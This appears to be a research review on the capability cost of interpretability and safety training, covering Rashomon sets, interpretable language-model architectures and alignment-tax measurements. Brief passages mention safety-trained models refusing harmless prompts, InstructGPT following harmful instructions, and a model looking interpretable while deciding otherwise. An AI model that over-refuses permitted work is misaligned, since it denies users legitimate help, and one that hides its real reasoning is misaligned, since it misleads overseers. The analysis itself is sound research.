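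The Rashomon set contains every model in a class whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the best model's. If the best model is wrong 20% of the time and the tolerance is one percentage point, the set contains every model that is wrong at most 21% of the time. These models can work in very different ways. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues give an example from FICO's credit data in their 2024 paper *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*. When they scrambled a column containing an outside estimate of each borrower's risk, the loss of a boosted-tree model rose by 18% and that of an additive model by only 1%, although the two had predicted defaults about equally well.

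In *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) ask when a Rashomon set will contain a simple model. In their first, artificial example, a class has 100,000 models, 1% of which are good enough to be in the Rashomon set, and the simple models are a random sample of 526 from the class. The chance that none of them is good is about 0.99⁵²⁶, or 0.5%. If only 0.1% of the class is good, the sample must contain 5,156 models to keep that chance equally low.

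Real simple models are not a random sample, so the general argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that every good complex model has a simple model that makes nearly the same predictions, as a shallow decision tree often can for a deeper one. The second is that a small change in predictions causes only a small change in loss. Under these assumptions, if the Rashomon set has room for four separate neighbourhoods, each contains a simple model, so the set contains at least four.

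These assumptions are hard to check in practice. The strongest form of the argument requires the set to consist of models that are nearly the best on all future data, which nobody can observe. Semenova, Rudin and Parr suggest checking indirectly, by seeing whether several standard algorithms perform about equally well on a dataset. If they do, the Rashomon set may be large, and it is probably worth looking for a simple model.

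### How noise leads to simpler models

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation of why these sets are often large. Noise here means randomness in the outcome. For example, two people with identical records may leave prison on the same day and only one of them be arrested again.

Noise makes a model's measured error more variable. Suppose a model is wrong 5% of the time, and then 20% of the recorded outcomes are flipped at random. Its error rises to 23%, and the typical random variation in a test on 1,000 cases rises from 0.7 to 1.3 percentage points. Results on the training data therefore become a worse guide to results on new data. An analyst who tests the model on separate data notices this and switches to a simpler class of models, such as shallower trees. A larger share of the models in this class perform almost as well as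 its best one, so an even simpler model may do equally well.

The evidence for these steps varies. The paper proves the first for several kinds of noise and the last for decision trees, under assumptions about the columns and the branches. It also reports that, across 19 datasets, the share of good models fell as model classes became more complex. In another experiment, the researchers added noise to 12 datasets by flipping up to a quarter of the outcomes, and the number of good trees rose on average. They acknowledge that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets rests more on experiments than on proofs.

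A large share of good models in a class does not by itself show that the class predicts well, because "good" means close to the best model in the same class. If every model in a class is equally poor, they all count as good. The argument therefore works only if the analyst has checked on separate data that the simpler class predicts as well as the complex one.

Noise also narrows the gap between models more directly. If two models are wrong 5% and 10% of the time, flipping 20% of the outcomes raises their error rates to 23% and 26%, so the gap shrinks from five points to three. The tax falls here because the noise has reduced the better model's advantage.

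Breiman saw a conflict between simplicity and accuracy, which he called the "Occam dilemma." Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that a large Rashomon effect makes this conflict disappear, provided there is enough noise and simple models can approximate complex ones.

Rudin also points out that Bruce Hoadley, a commenter on Breiman's 2001 paper, had seen no such conflict. Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), reported that all his models with 27 to 36 borrower characteristics performed equally well on test data. His scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman replied that this was an exception, but Rudin considers it the norm.

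Rudin goes too far when she says that complex neural networks haven't made much progress on many noisy problems "because they can't". Black boxes had a moderate but fairly consistent lead on the TabArena leaderboard. The theory allows for this, because a Rashomon set includes models that perform within a chosen tolerance of the best one. If the tolerance is one point, a simple model in the set may still be up to one point worse than the best model. The Rashomon argument can show that the performance loss from using a simple model is probably small, but not that it is zero.

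### When a constraint has to reduce accuracy

*Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) states that a trade-off arises when none of the accurate models is interpretable. For example, suppose a table has two yes-or-no columns, and the outcome is yes when exactly one of them is yes. An additive model without pair terms must get at least one of the four combinations wrong. If the combinations are equally common, its error is at least 25%, however much data it has, while a model that can combine the columns makes no errors. Adding one pair term to the additive model eliminates the error, so whether there is a trade-off depends on exactly which models count as interpretable.

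Rudin, Zhong and colleagues say that Rashomon sets can be extremely small when a complicated function determines the outcome without noise. They use this to explain why a simple approximation of an existing black box, which is itself a complicated function with no noise in its output, generally loses accuracy. A simple model trained on the real, noisy outcomes may lose none. Simple models can also do well on data with little noise. Almost any method does well on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with little noise, because the digits are so easy to tell apart.

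Requiring a model to be interpretable may make it take too much computation to find, even if an interpretable model exists that is as accurate as any other. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of rules with three alternatives, such as "low income and high debt, or two missed payments and no savings, or a recent bankruptcy". Under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient algorithm can always learn a rule in this form, even when one fits the data perfectly. An algorithm can efficiently learn an equivalent rule in a different form, but for a table with 20 yes-or-no columns, that rule can have up to 64,000 conditions.

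### Does the argument apply to safe language models?

Rudin describes computer vision and language as non-noisy problems, where the Rashomon effect may be weaker. The correct label for a picture of a chair, for example, doesn't vary. Language seems to fit this description only partly. A sum has one right answer, but many words could follow "She walked to the", so even an ideal model would often fail to predict the next one. Still, noise leads to simpler models only when there is too little data to train a complex model well. Developers of language models have enormous amounts of text, so noise probably does much less to favour simple models.

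Safety training also differs from a limit on complexity. Refusal training doesn't change the number of parameters in a model, and there is no obvious reason why learning to refuse dangerous requests would reduce overfitting in mathematics. So the statistical gain in the worked example probably doesn't carry over to refusal training.

The idea that many nearly equal models may include a safe one carries over better. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of research on nearly equal models, notes that models with similar performance can still differ in, for example, how well they cope with unfamiliar kinds of data. They could also differ in safety, especially if harmful requests are a small part of what they handle. A safe model could then give almost the same answers as an unsafe one to all other requests.

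Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, make a version of this precise. They consider a model that a developer fine-tunes on a task while also training it on safety examples, with a weight λ on the safety examples. They prove that the resulting loss in performance on the task is at most

λ × the sum, over prompts in both datasets, of (the prompt's share of the safety data × the disagreement between the desired answers)

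If the two datasets have no prompts in common, the limit is zero. But if a question about exploiting a software flaw appears with a refusal in the safety data and with an answer in the programming data, no model can fully satisfy both. Doubling the weight on safety doubles the limit.

The theorem assumes that the model can represent the desired answer to every prompt and that training finds the best solution. Real models are useful because they generalise from one prompt to similar ones, but for the same reason, a model trained to refuse a dangerous question can also refuse a harmless one that resembles it. Safety training could therefore reduce performance even if the two datasets share no prompts.

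Chen and colleagues tested their theory on Llama-2-7B, an open language model from Meta. Their "safety data" was Orca, a collection of general instructions with answers from GPT-4. The loss was smallest when the task was editing code, which overlapped little with Orca, and larger when the task was following general instructions. This supports the idea that overlap matters, but the experiment did not test refusals.

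In Young's geometric theory, safety and each ability are directions inside the model. Under this theory, the largest safety gain that a training update of a fixed size can make without changing a given ability is the largest possible gain times the sine of the angle between the two directions. At 60 degrees, this is 87% of the largest possible gain. The tax rate does not distinguish improvement from harm. By Young's equations, an update aimed directly at safety improves the ability at 60 degrees and harms it by the same amount at 120 degrees, yet the tax rate is a quarter in both cases.

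Researchers have made some models safer while keeping them nearly as capable. Niu and colleagues trained a model with only 40% of a public collection of safety examples, with little loss in general ability. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* reports a similar result for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. One version of the training raised the model's score on StrongReject, a test of resistance to harmful requests, from 45 to 86. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 73.5 to 73.1, and its score for following instructions fell from 64.3 to 62.9.

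Nobody seems to have measured how common such models are. According to *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025), researchers can list whole Rashomon sets for small decision trees, small additive models and simple scoring systems, but can only sample them for larger models. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) describes a full list as infeasible even for multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network that is usually far smaller than a modern language model. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) stresses that a sample covers only the good models that the chosen training procedures can reach, so a safe model could exist and never appear in it.

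Training also won't necessarily pick the safe model from a set of nearly equal ones. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a model drawn at random from a Rashomon set may discriminate much more than the fairest model in it. Developers have to search for the property they want, and the result depends on how they search. In the Qwen experiment, the researchers tried to protect the model's general abilities by keeping safety updates away from directions derived from other data. The instruction-following score fell to 62.9 when those directions came from truthfulness data and to 58.0 when they came from helpfulness data.

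## What does interpretability cost in image and language models?

A short list of rules or a set of curves can be both accurate and readable when the data is a table, because the columns already mean something to people. A model receives a photograph as a grid of brightness values and a sentence as a string of code numbers, and a curve for the brightness of one pixel would explain nothing. Researchers who want an interpretable model of images or text must therefore first make the model build meaningful quantities of its own. The capability penalties they report range from roughly zero to a thousandfold increase in compute.

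### Concepts and prototypes in image models

In 2020 Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model, which makes a prediction in two steps. To identify a bird, it first estimates a list of features that people have labelled in the training photographs, such as wing colour or bill shape. It then names the species from that list alone. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) explains that the second step is linear in the original design, so the prediction is a weighted sum of concepts that anyone can read. A user who notices that the model has mistaken a grey wing for a blue one can correct the entry and get a new prediction.

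The best-known prototype network, which Chaofan Chen, Cynthia Rudin and others published in 2019, compares patches of a new photograph with patches from its training photographs and adds up the similarities for each species. A user can then see which head or wing in a training photograph led to the answer.

The first reported gaps in accuracy were small. On a standard collection of 200 bird species, Koh's best bottleneck model identified about 80% of the birds correctly, compared with about 82.5% for a similar network trained without concepts. On grading arthritis in knee X-rays, the bottleneck models did slightly better than the ordinary one. Chen and Rudin's prototype networks lost at most 3.5 percentage points compared with ordinary versions of the same networks, and some were more accurate. In 2023 Tuomas Oikarinen and colleagues replaced the human labels with concepts that a language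 model proposed, which let them train on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. Their model identified about 72% of test images correctly, compared with about 76% for the ordinary network it was built on.

This kind of gap can come from the model's design. If two species differ in a way that nobody labelled, a model that sees only the labelled concepts can't tell them apart. Later designs add a channel of unlabelled concepts for whatever the labels miss. This recovers the lost information, but the extra channel is harder for people to read. The problem is worse for language, because no list of concepts covers everything people write about.

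### Weight-sparse transformers

Nearly all modern language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token, which is a word or part of a word, into a long list of numbers and passes the list through many layers. In each layer, attention copies information from one token to another, and a block of neurons calculates new numbers from the list. The weights, which make up most of the model's parameters, set how strongly each number affects the next ones.

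In an ordinary (dense) transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron depends on every entry in the list. Individual neurons tend to respond to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the crowding of features into limited space, which Young's geometric theory also relies on.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to keep neurons from taking part in dozens of unrelated calculations by removing most of their connections. A neuron with only a handful of connections can't easily do this. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every part of the model and set the rest to zero. The model started dense and gradually reached the target sparsity, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

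Researchers at OpenAI trained small models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could still do the task when they froze everything else at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with similar validation loss. When the researchers removed a circuit and left the rest of the model intact, performance on the task collapsed, which showed that the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

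The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another records its type, and attention copies the type to the place where the quotation has to close. A different circuit decides whether to close one bracket or two at the end of a list. It detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close only one bracket when a nested list needed two. The model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a mistake from a circuit diagram is much stronger evidence of understanding than finding a small circuit. But the researchers analysed only three circuits by hand, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

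Sparsity and model size affect the trade-off between capability and interpretability differently. Validation loss measures capability and circuit size measures interpretability, with lower being better for both. The frontier is the curve of the best available combinations. If developers keep the total number of weights fixed and allow fewer of them to be nonzero, circuits shrink but loss rises, so they move along the frontier, giving up capability for interpretability. If they make the model wider, the whole frontier moves towards lower loss and smaller circuits.

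Suppose a model is limited to one million nonzero weights. Training has far more ways to arrange them in a model with 100 million positions than in one with 10 million. The larger model can use any arrangement available to the smaller one, and many others, so it can reach a lower loss. It also spreads the same million connections over more neurons, so each neuron has fewer. Gao and colleagues found that enlarging a model this way improved both capability and interpretability. Longer training also lowered the loss, but it generally made the circuits larger and so less interpretable.

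A developer can therefore avoid some of the loss in capability by paying for a larger model, but this is very expensive. In their discussion of limitations, Gao and colleagues roughly estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as a dense model of comparable capability. At those rates, a model that would normally cost $1 million to train would cost between $100 million and $1 billion, and the cost of each answer would rise by a similar factor.

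Some of this multiple comes from the chips. Graphics processors get most of their speed from units that multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, these units perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks, so the processor either multiplies a huge number of zeros or uses the slower units. Training also leaves many neurons permanently inactive, though better methods might fix this. Gao and colleagues expect better software to help considerably, but they argue that even purpose-built hardware could not make scattered weights as efficient as dense ones. They also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability, and they don't expect such models ever to match the most capable ones.

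One proposal is to leave the capable, dense model as it is and train a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate between the two at each layer. In early tests, researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, used a bridge to translate the change, and made the dense model much more likely to choose the other type. A sparse model that covered only a narrow range of behaviour, such as deception or refusals, would need less compute than one that covered everything. The dense model would lose no capability, and the only added burden would be the compute for the sparse model. The evidence so far comes from two tasks in a four-layer model, and the effect was weaker on one of them.

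### Parity bottleneck layers

Many researchers look for features in an already trained model with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the model's internal numbers as a sum of a few features from a very long list. Like the SHAP explanations that Rudin objects to, the result is only an approximation, and the features it finds may not be the ones the model uses. Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, build the rewriting into the model. Before each block of neurons, a bottleneck replaces the incoming numbers with a sum of a few dozen features. The neurons receive nothing else, so any information that affects them must appear in the list of active features. The attention parts of the model are not restricted in this way.

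A bottleneck like this normally needs a huge stored table with one row of numbers for every possible feature. Mack and colleagues avoid the table by calculating each row from the feature's own number. Feature 13, for example, is 1101 in binary. Each entry in its row depends on the parity of a fixed selection of those digits. The entry is positive if the selection contains an even number of ones and negative if it contains an odd number. An entry that uses the first two digits is positive because both are ones, while an entry that uses the first, second and fourth is negative because all three are ones. The rule produces rows nearly at right angles to one another, so the features interfere very little.

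The model also avoids checking every feature by scoring a first level of broad candidates, then examining only the second-level features linked to the best of them. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, this two-level bottleneck made training 1.22 times slower per token, compared with 3.15 times slower for a conventional bottleneck with a stored table.

Slower processing is only part of the tax, because the constrained model also learns less from each token. After 20 billion tokens of training, the 1.3-billion-parameter model had a validation loss of 2.808. A dense model of the same size reached 2.828 after only 3.0 billion. The compute multiple is the product of the two ratios:

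(20 ÷ 3.0) × 1.22 ≈ 6.7 × 1.22 ≈ 8

The same calculation for the smaller models in the study gives a higher figure.

| Size | Tokens, constrained model | Tokens, dense baseline | Ratio of tokens | Ratio of time per token | Compute multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 205 million parameters | 20 billion | 2.13 billion | 9.4 | 1.47 | about 14 |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 20 billion | 3.0 billion | 6.7 | 1.22 | about 8 |

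Mack and colleagues report a multiple of 8 to 14 for models with 1.3 billion parameters. Their measurements at that size support the lower end. A slower, three-level bottleneck that needed the same number of tokens would raise the multiple to about 10, and the figure of 14 comes from the smaller model. The multiple may therefore fall as models grow, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

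The result depends heavily on how the researchers trained the baseline. Training programs usually make smaller and smaller adjustments towards the end of a run, and the loss drops noticeably as they do, so a run stopped early misses much of that drop. Mack and colleagues first trained a dense model on a schedule meant for 26 billion tokens and stopped it after 6.82 billion, when its loss was close enough to the constrained model's. They then trained another on a schedule designed to finish at 3.0 billion tokens, and it reached about the same loss. The interrupted run would have given a token ratio of 2.9 and a compute multiple of about 3.6. They used the second run as the baseline, which more than doubled the reported compute multiple. For the smaller model, they used a baseline stopped at 2.13 billion tokens of a planned 10 billion, so the true multiple at that size is probably above 14.

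Most of the interpretability tests at the larger size used a different version of the model from the one behind the headline multiple of 8. This version was trained with two extra objectives that make its features easier to interpret. Its loss was slightly higher, at 2.842, and it scored 26.4% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, compared with 31.1% for the version behind the headline figure and 29.3% for a dense baseline. Its tax must therefore be somewhat higher than 8.

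In return, users get features they can edit to change the model's behaviour. Mack and colleagues edited a few features to try to reverse the model's answers on three small tasks, such as choosing "he" or "she" after an occupation. This took fewer edits than with sparse autoencoders on a dense model. When they strengthened features to push the model's writing towards a topic, the text also stayed more fluent. But the features did worse than those of both sparse autoencoders in a test of how well a language model could describe them.

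### The concept module in Steerling-8B

Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model from Guide Labs, applies the concept bottleneck to text. Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, which sells interpretable AI, so they have a commercial interest in finding that interpretability reduces capability only slightly.

The company's concept module sits at the very end of the model, just before it chooses a token. It splits the score of every possible token into three parts:

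score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The 33,732 named concepts came from a program that labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text. One covers academic and commercial publishing, and it raises the scores of tokens such as "ISBN" and "Penguin". Training also produces 101,196 unnamed concepts for patterns that the labels miss. Because the contributions are added together, a user can see exactly how much each concept contributed to the choice of a token, and can strengthen or suppress it.

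To measure how much the module worsens performance, Madsen and colleagues trained models of many sizes with and without it. Some were standard models that predict the next token. Others were diffusion models, the same type as Steerling-8B, which learn to fill in hidden tokens. The researchers fitted curves to the validation losses and concluded that the module raises the loss by a small amount that doesn't change with scale. This result would be important if it held, because the other two methods need at least eight times the compute.

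The offset, however, is a change in an exponent. In these fits, the best achievable loss is proportional to compute raised to a power, which is −0.060 for the standard models without the module and −0.070 with it. Ten times as much compute then lowers the loss by about 13% without the module and 15% with it. For the diffusion models, the figures are 11% and 15%. Because the exponents differ, the gap between the curves changes as compute increases, so a fixed offset in the exponent can't mean a fixed reduction in capability.

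According to Madsen and colleagues, the smallest models with the module do badly for their compute, which makes the later improvement look steeper than it is. This explanation is more likely than the literal reading of the fits, in which models with the module eventually overtake models without it. The list of concepts is the same length for every model, so the module makes up about 89% of the parameters in a model whose main part has 10 million, but only about 4% in Steerling-8B. By the paper's formula for compute, the module nearly triples the calculation per token in the smallest model and adds 3–4% in the largest.

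A buyer would most want to know how much worse a model with the module is at the same compute. Madsen and colleagues plot the losses but give no figure for this gap, though the exponents allow a rough lower limit. Both kinds of model have results between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations. Loss fell faster over that range in models with the module, so if they had no advantage at 10²⁰ operations, they must have been behind at 10¹⁹. In that case, the standard models with the module would have needed at least 10^(0.010/0.060), or about 1.5 times, the compute of those without it to reach the same loss at 10¹⁹ operations. For the diffusion models the figure is 10^(0.019/0.053), or about 2.3 times. These multiples apply to small models and would probably shrink as the module became a smaller part of the model, but we can't tell from this study how far.

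That shared range is only tenfold. Madsen and colleagues describe their evidence as covering three orders of magnitude of compute, but the budgets in the matched experiments range from 6 × 10¹⁸ to about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50. The wider range seems to include Steerling-8B, which used 7.6 × 10²² operations and has no matching model without the module.

The researchers also estimated the loss that each kind of model would approach with unlimited compute, but the estimates are so imprecise that they give almost no information about the long-run tax. For the standard models, the estimated loss was 1.86 without the module and 1.19 with it, which would again favour the module, but the 90% interval around the second figure runs from about 0.5 to 1.6. For diffusion models with the module, the interval runs from about 0.1 to 2.5.

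The team tested its curves on Steerling-8B. Using only the small models, it predicted a loss of 2.61, and the finished model had a loss of 2.72. The difference of 0.11 means the model gave the correct token about 10% less probability than expected on a typical prediction. This is a fairly good forecast for a model with about 250 times the compute of the largest experiment behind it, and it suggests that developers can plan such models in advance. But the predicted and actual losses are both for models with the module, so the forecast would have been just as accurate whether the tax at this size was 1% or 50%.

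The remaining evidence compares Steerling-8B with other companies' models. It comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. Those models were trained on different data, and data quality strongly affects benchmark scores. Good training data could be masking a substantial loss of capability from making Steerling-8B interpretable, or its smaller amount of training compute could explain the whole gap.

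One reason to expect only a small loss of capability is that the module constrains the model very little. The remainder contains whatever the concepts fail to capture, so the three parts always add up to exactly what the model would have used without the module. During training, the program sometimes drops the remainder to discourage the model from relying on it. The researchers also removed it permanently from a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, so that every prediction had to pass through the concepts. The model's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending from four options, fell from about 36% to 31%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model lost nearly half of its ability above chance. The researchers avoided this loss by keeping the remainder.

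In Steerling-8B, concepts account for about 88% of the contributions to the scores and the remainder for 12%. The 88% includes concepts that nobody has named. When people looked at the words most typical of a sample of the named concepts, they judged 55% of the concepts to be recognisable ideas and 17% to be incoherent or noisy, with the rest in between.

### Do the named concepts drive the output?

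In a forum post about the release of *Steerling-8B*, a sceptical reader argued that the training could make the model look interpretable without giving the named concepts any real effect on its decisions. The model might learn to match the labels it is rewarded for matching, but make its decisions in some other way. An earlier version of *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* on the company's website accepts the standard behind this objection. It requires that changing the concepts in an explanation affect the prediction as the explanation implies, and that those concepts account for enough of the prediction.

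The objection is too strong when applied to the last step. The scores are sums, so removing a concept's contribution changes them by that amount. But the module comes after all 32 layers of the model, and nothing constrains how those layers work. The module can show that a concept related to publishing contributed to a word, but not why the model wrote about publishing.

A concept can also come to encode information unrelated to its name. The team tries to prevent this by replacing the model's own estimates with the correct labels for part of the training. When they phased out the replacement completely in one experiment, the capability scores stayed the same, but the match between concepts and their names fell from about 3.7 to 2.6 on a five-point scale. A developer who watched only the benchmarks would have missed this loss of interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez,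 Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the field's risks.

### Comparing the compute multiples

| Method | What people can follow | Compute multiple | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformers | The connections behind a simple behaviour, from input to output | 100–1,000 | A rough estimate from small models of Python code |
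| Parity bottleneck layers | The features that enter each block of neurons | About 8 | One matched pair of models with 1.3 billion parameters |
| Concept module | The topics that contribute to the choice of each token | Not reported | Matched models over a tenfold range of compute, and one large model without a twin |

Mack and colleagues put the cost of training their 1.3-billion-parameter model at about $640. A dense model with the same loss would cost about an eighth as much, or $80. If Gao and colleagues' estimate applied at this size, a weight-sparse model would cost between $8,000 and $80,000. The concept module would add only a few dollars for its own calculations, plus the cost of any compute needed to offset harm to the model's predictions. These figures exclude the development tax of labelling a trillion tokens, which only the concept module requires.

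The three methods provide different kinds of interpretability, so the concept module does not necessarily offer the best tradeoff between interpretability and capability. A company that wants its chatbot to avoid a topic may need only a list of named topics whose influence it can reduce. Someone who wants to know whether a model is deceiving its users needs to follow the calculation that led to the answer, which a list of topics at the last step doesn't reveal. Weight-sparse models come closest to revealing that calculation, but only for tasks like matching quotation marks. A developer could also read the intermediate steps that a reasoning model writes, which requires no new architecture.

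Stricter constraints seem to reduce capability more. The method that loses the most capability restricts every connection in the model, while the one that loses the least leaves nearly everything as it was and allows a remainder at the end. Guide Labs' own experiment without the remainder supports this, since capability fell as soon as the constraint became strict. The Rashomon argument leaves open the possibility that interpretable models with much smaller losses exist and that nobody has found a way to train them. To compare the methods fairly, researchers would have to train all three on the same text and give people the same task with each, such as predicting when the model will make a mistake. So far, only Gao and colleagues have shown that people can predict a model's mistakes this way, using a model that closes brackets.

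## Does alignment training lower the scores of chat models?

Alignment training such as RLHF does not change a language model's size or structure, so researchers can compare the model's scores on the same benchmark before and after training. They have done this since 2021, with results ranging from large losses to modest gains. Some of the losses have little to do with safety, because this training usually teaches a model to follow instructions as well as to avoid harm.

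### Early tests at Anthropic

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) reports one of the first measurements of how alignment affects scores at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. The researchers put 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in total, before each question, and used no human feedback. The assistant in these conversations was always polite, helpful and accurate, but none of them showed it refusing a harmful request.

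Askell and colleagues tried this on models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. On two tests of Python programming, the smaller models did significantly worse with the conversations than without them, presumably because the extra text interfered with their answers. The two largest models did noticeably better with the conversations. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict a passage's last word, models of every size scored slightly lower with the conversations, but changing the format of the questions affected the scores much more. Askell and colleagues caution that stronger methods of alignment might still reduce capability.

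Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used RLHF to make models both helpful and harmless, then averaged their scores on seven benchmarks. The small models scored much lower after this training. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored higher than before when the questions came without worked examples, and about the same when the prompt included some. The researchers wrote that, for large models, the answer to whether alignment training compromises capabilities seems to be "an almost-categorical no".

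The evidence that large models lost nothing on these tests is stronger than the evidence that they gained anything. RLHF made no difference on average when models were given worked examples, which show a pretrained model that it should answer the question. The gain without examples therefore probably came from learning to answer questions rather than from greater knowledge.

Small models may have done worse partly because the training data suited the largest models best. Bai and colleagues collected their human feedback using conversations with 52-billion-parameter models.

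### What InstructGPT lost

InstructGPT shows that alignment training can lower a large model's scores a great deal. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compares GPT-3 with versions trained to follow instructions. The table gives scores out of 100 for the largest size, 175 billion parameters, with worked examples in the prompt. The last column is for a version trained with GPT-3's original training text mixed into the RLHF stage.

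| Test | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with original text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| Answering questions about a passage (SQuAD) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reading that requires arithmetic (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| Translating French into English | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

A model more than three times the size of Anthropic's largest lost 18 points on SQuAD after RLHF alone. Mixing the original training text into RLHF recovered all of that loss and about three quarters of the losses on DROP and translation.

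Scores recovered much less without worked examples. GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP in that setting, RLHF alone lowered the score to 13.1, and including the original text in training raised it only to 15.2. Part of this loss may come from a change in style. DROP is scored by how many words an answer shares with the expected one, so a correct answer in a full sentence scores lower than the same answer in two words. Worked examples show the model how short its answer should be.

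InstructGPT is probably the best-known example of an alignment tax, but none of its drop in scores came from learning to refuse. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness during training, and they acknowledge that the model follows harmful instructions in most cases. When they told it to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3.

### Forgetting and two ways to reduce it

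The usual explanation for these losses is forgetting. A language model uses the same parameters for translation, arithmetic and conversation. RLHF changes those parameters, and if its examples contain no French, nothing in the training prevents the changes from damaging the model's French.

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, tracked test scores during the alignment training of OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters. As training raised the model's reward (its score for producing preferred answers), its translation and reading comprehension scores kept falling. Its common sense scores rose at first and then fell.

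One remedy is to keep practising the old material. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT to maximise

reward − β × drift + γ × success at predicting the original text

where drift is how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave before RLHF. The weights β and γ set how much the other two terms count. Raising β alone didn't work. In a smaller version of the model, even a penalty 100 times the usual size failed to restore the benchmark scores, and it reduced the reward significantly. The model had to see the old text again.

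This remedy roughly doubled the length of the RLHF stage, but the whole stage, including the remedy, took only about 1.6% as much compute as training GPT-3.

Replaying old training data is less practical for anyone who lacks the original data, which companies often keep private. A sample of the data also covers very little of what the model learned. Lin and colleagues replayed up to four times as much old text as they used for RLHF, but this was only about 0.01% of the original data.

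Their preferred remedy needs no old data. They average each parameter's values from before and after RLHF:

new value = (1 − α) × value before + α × value after

If a parameter was 0.40 before RLHF and 0.60 after it, an α of 0.5 gives 0.50 and an α of 0.2 gives 0.44. A developer can try many values of α without retraining the model. Averaging beat replaying old text on two of three benchmarks, and it gave a better combination of reward and retained ability than nearly all the other methods the researchers tried, though it still gave up some reward.

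Lin and colleagues suggest that averaging works because the two versions of the model rely on partly different features, and the average can draw on both sets. This should help most where the old and new tasks need similar features. For example, the lowest layers of a model represent the meanings of words, which matter for both translation and conversation. Averaging only those layers improved both the reward and the benchmark scores. The researchers then developed a version of the method that uses a different α for each group of layers.

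### GPT-4's exam results

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the model before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams, with worked examples in the prompts. The average score was 73.7% before and 74.0% after. During RLHF, OpenAI rewarded the model for refusing requests such as how to build a bomb.

Scores on individual exams moved much more than the average, rising on 13 and falling on 15. Microeconomics dropped from 90% to 77%, while chemistry rose from 58% to 72%. Much of this variation is probably due to chance, because the exams are short. The AMC 12, a school mathematics competition, has 25 questions, so its rise from 20% to 32% amounts to three more correct answers.

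This variation also makes the average less precise than it looks. If the 28 exams are treated as a random sample of possible exams, the 95% interval for the average change runs from a loss of about 2.3 points to a gain of about 2.9. The comparison is good evidence against a large loss on exams like these, but it is also consistent with a loss of two points. Learning to refuse could also have lowered the scores while learning to follow instructions raised them by about as much.

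### Calibration and variety

The probabilities a model assigns to its answers can become less reliable even if its accuracy stays the same. When a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 80% are correct, for example. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was highly calibrated on a subset of MMLU before RLHF and significantly less so afterwards. Accuracy scores don't measure calibration because they depend only on which answer the model ranks first.

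The loss is not very surprising. Pretraining penalises a model for assigning the wrong probabilities to the next word, whereas RLHF rewards answers that people like.

Users can recover some of the lost calibration by asking the model how confident it is. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that the probabilities GPT-4 stated in words were substantially better calibrated than its internal probabilities, even after a standard statistical correction to the internal ones. The model therefore retains at least some information about its uncertainty after RLHF.

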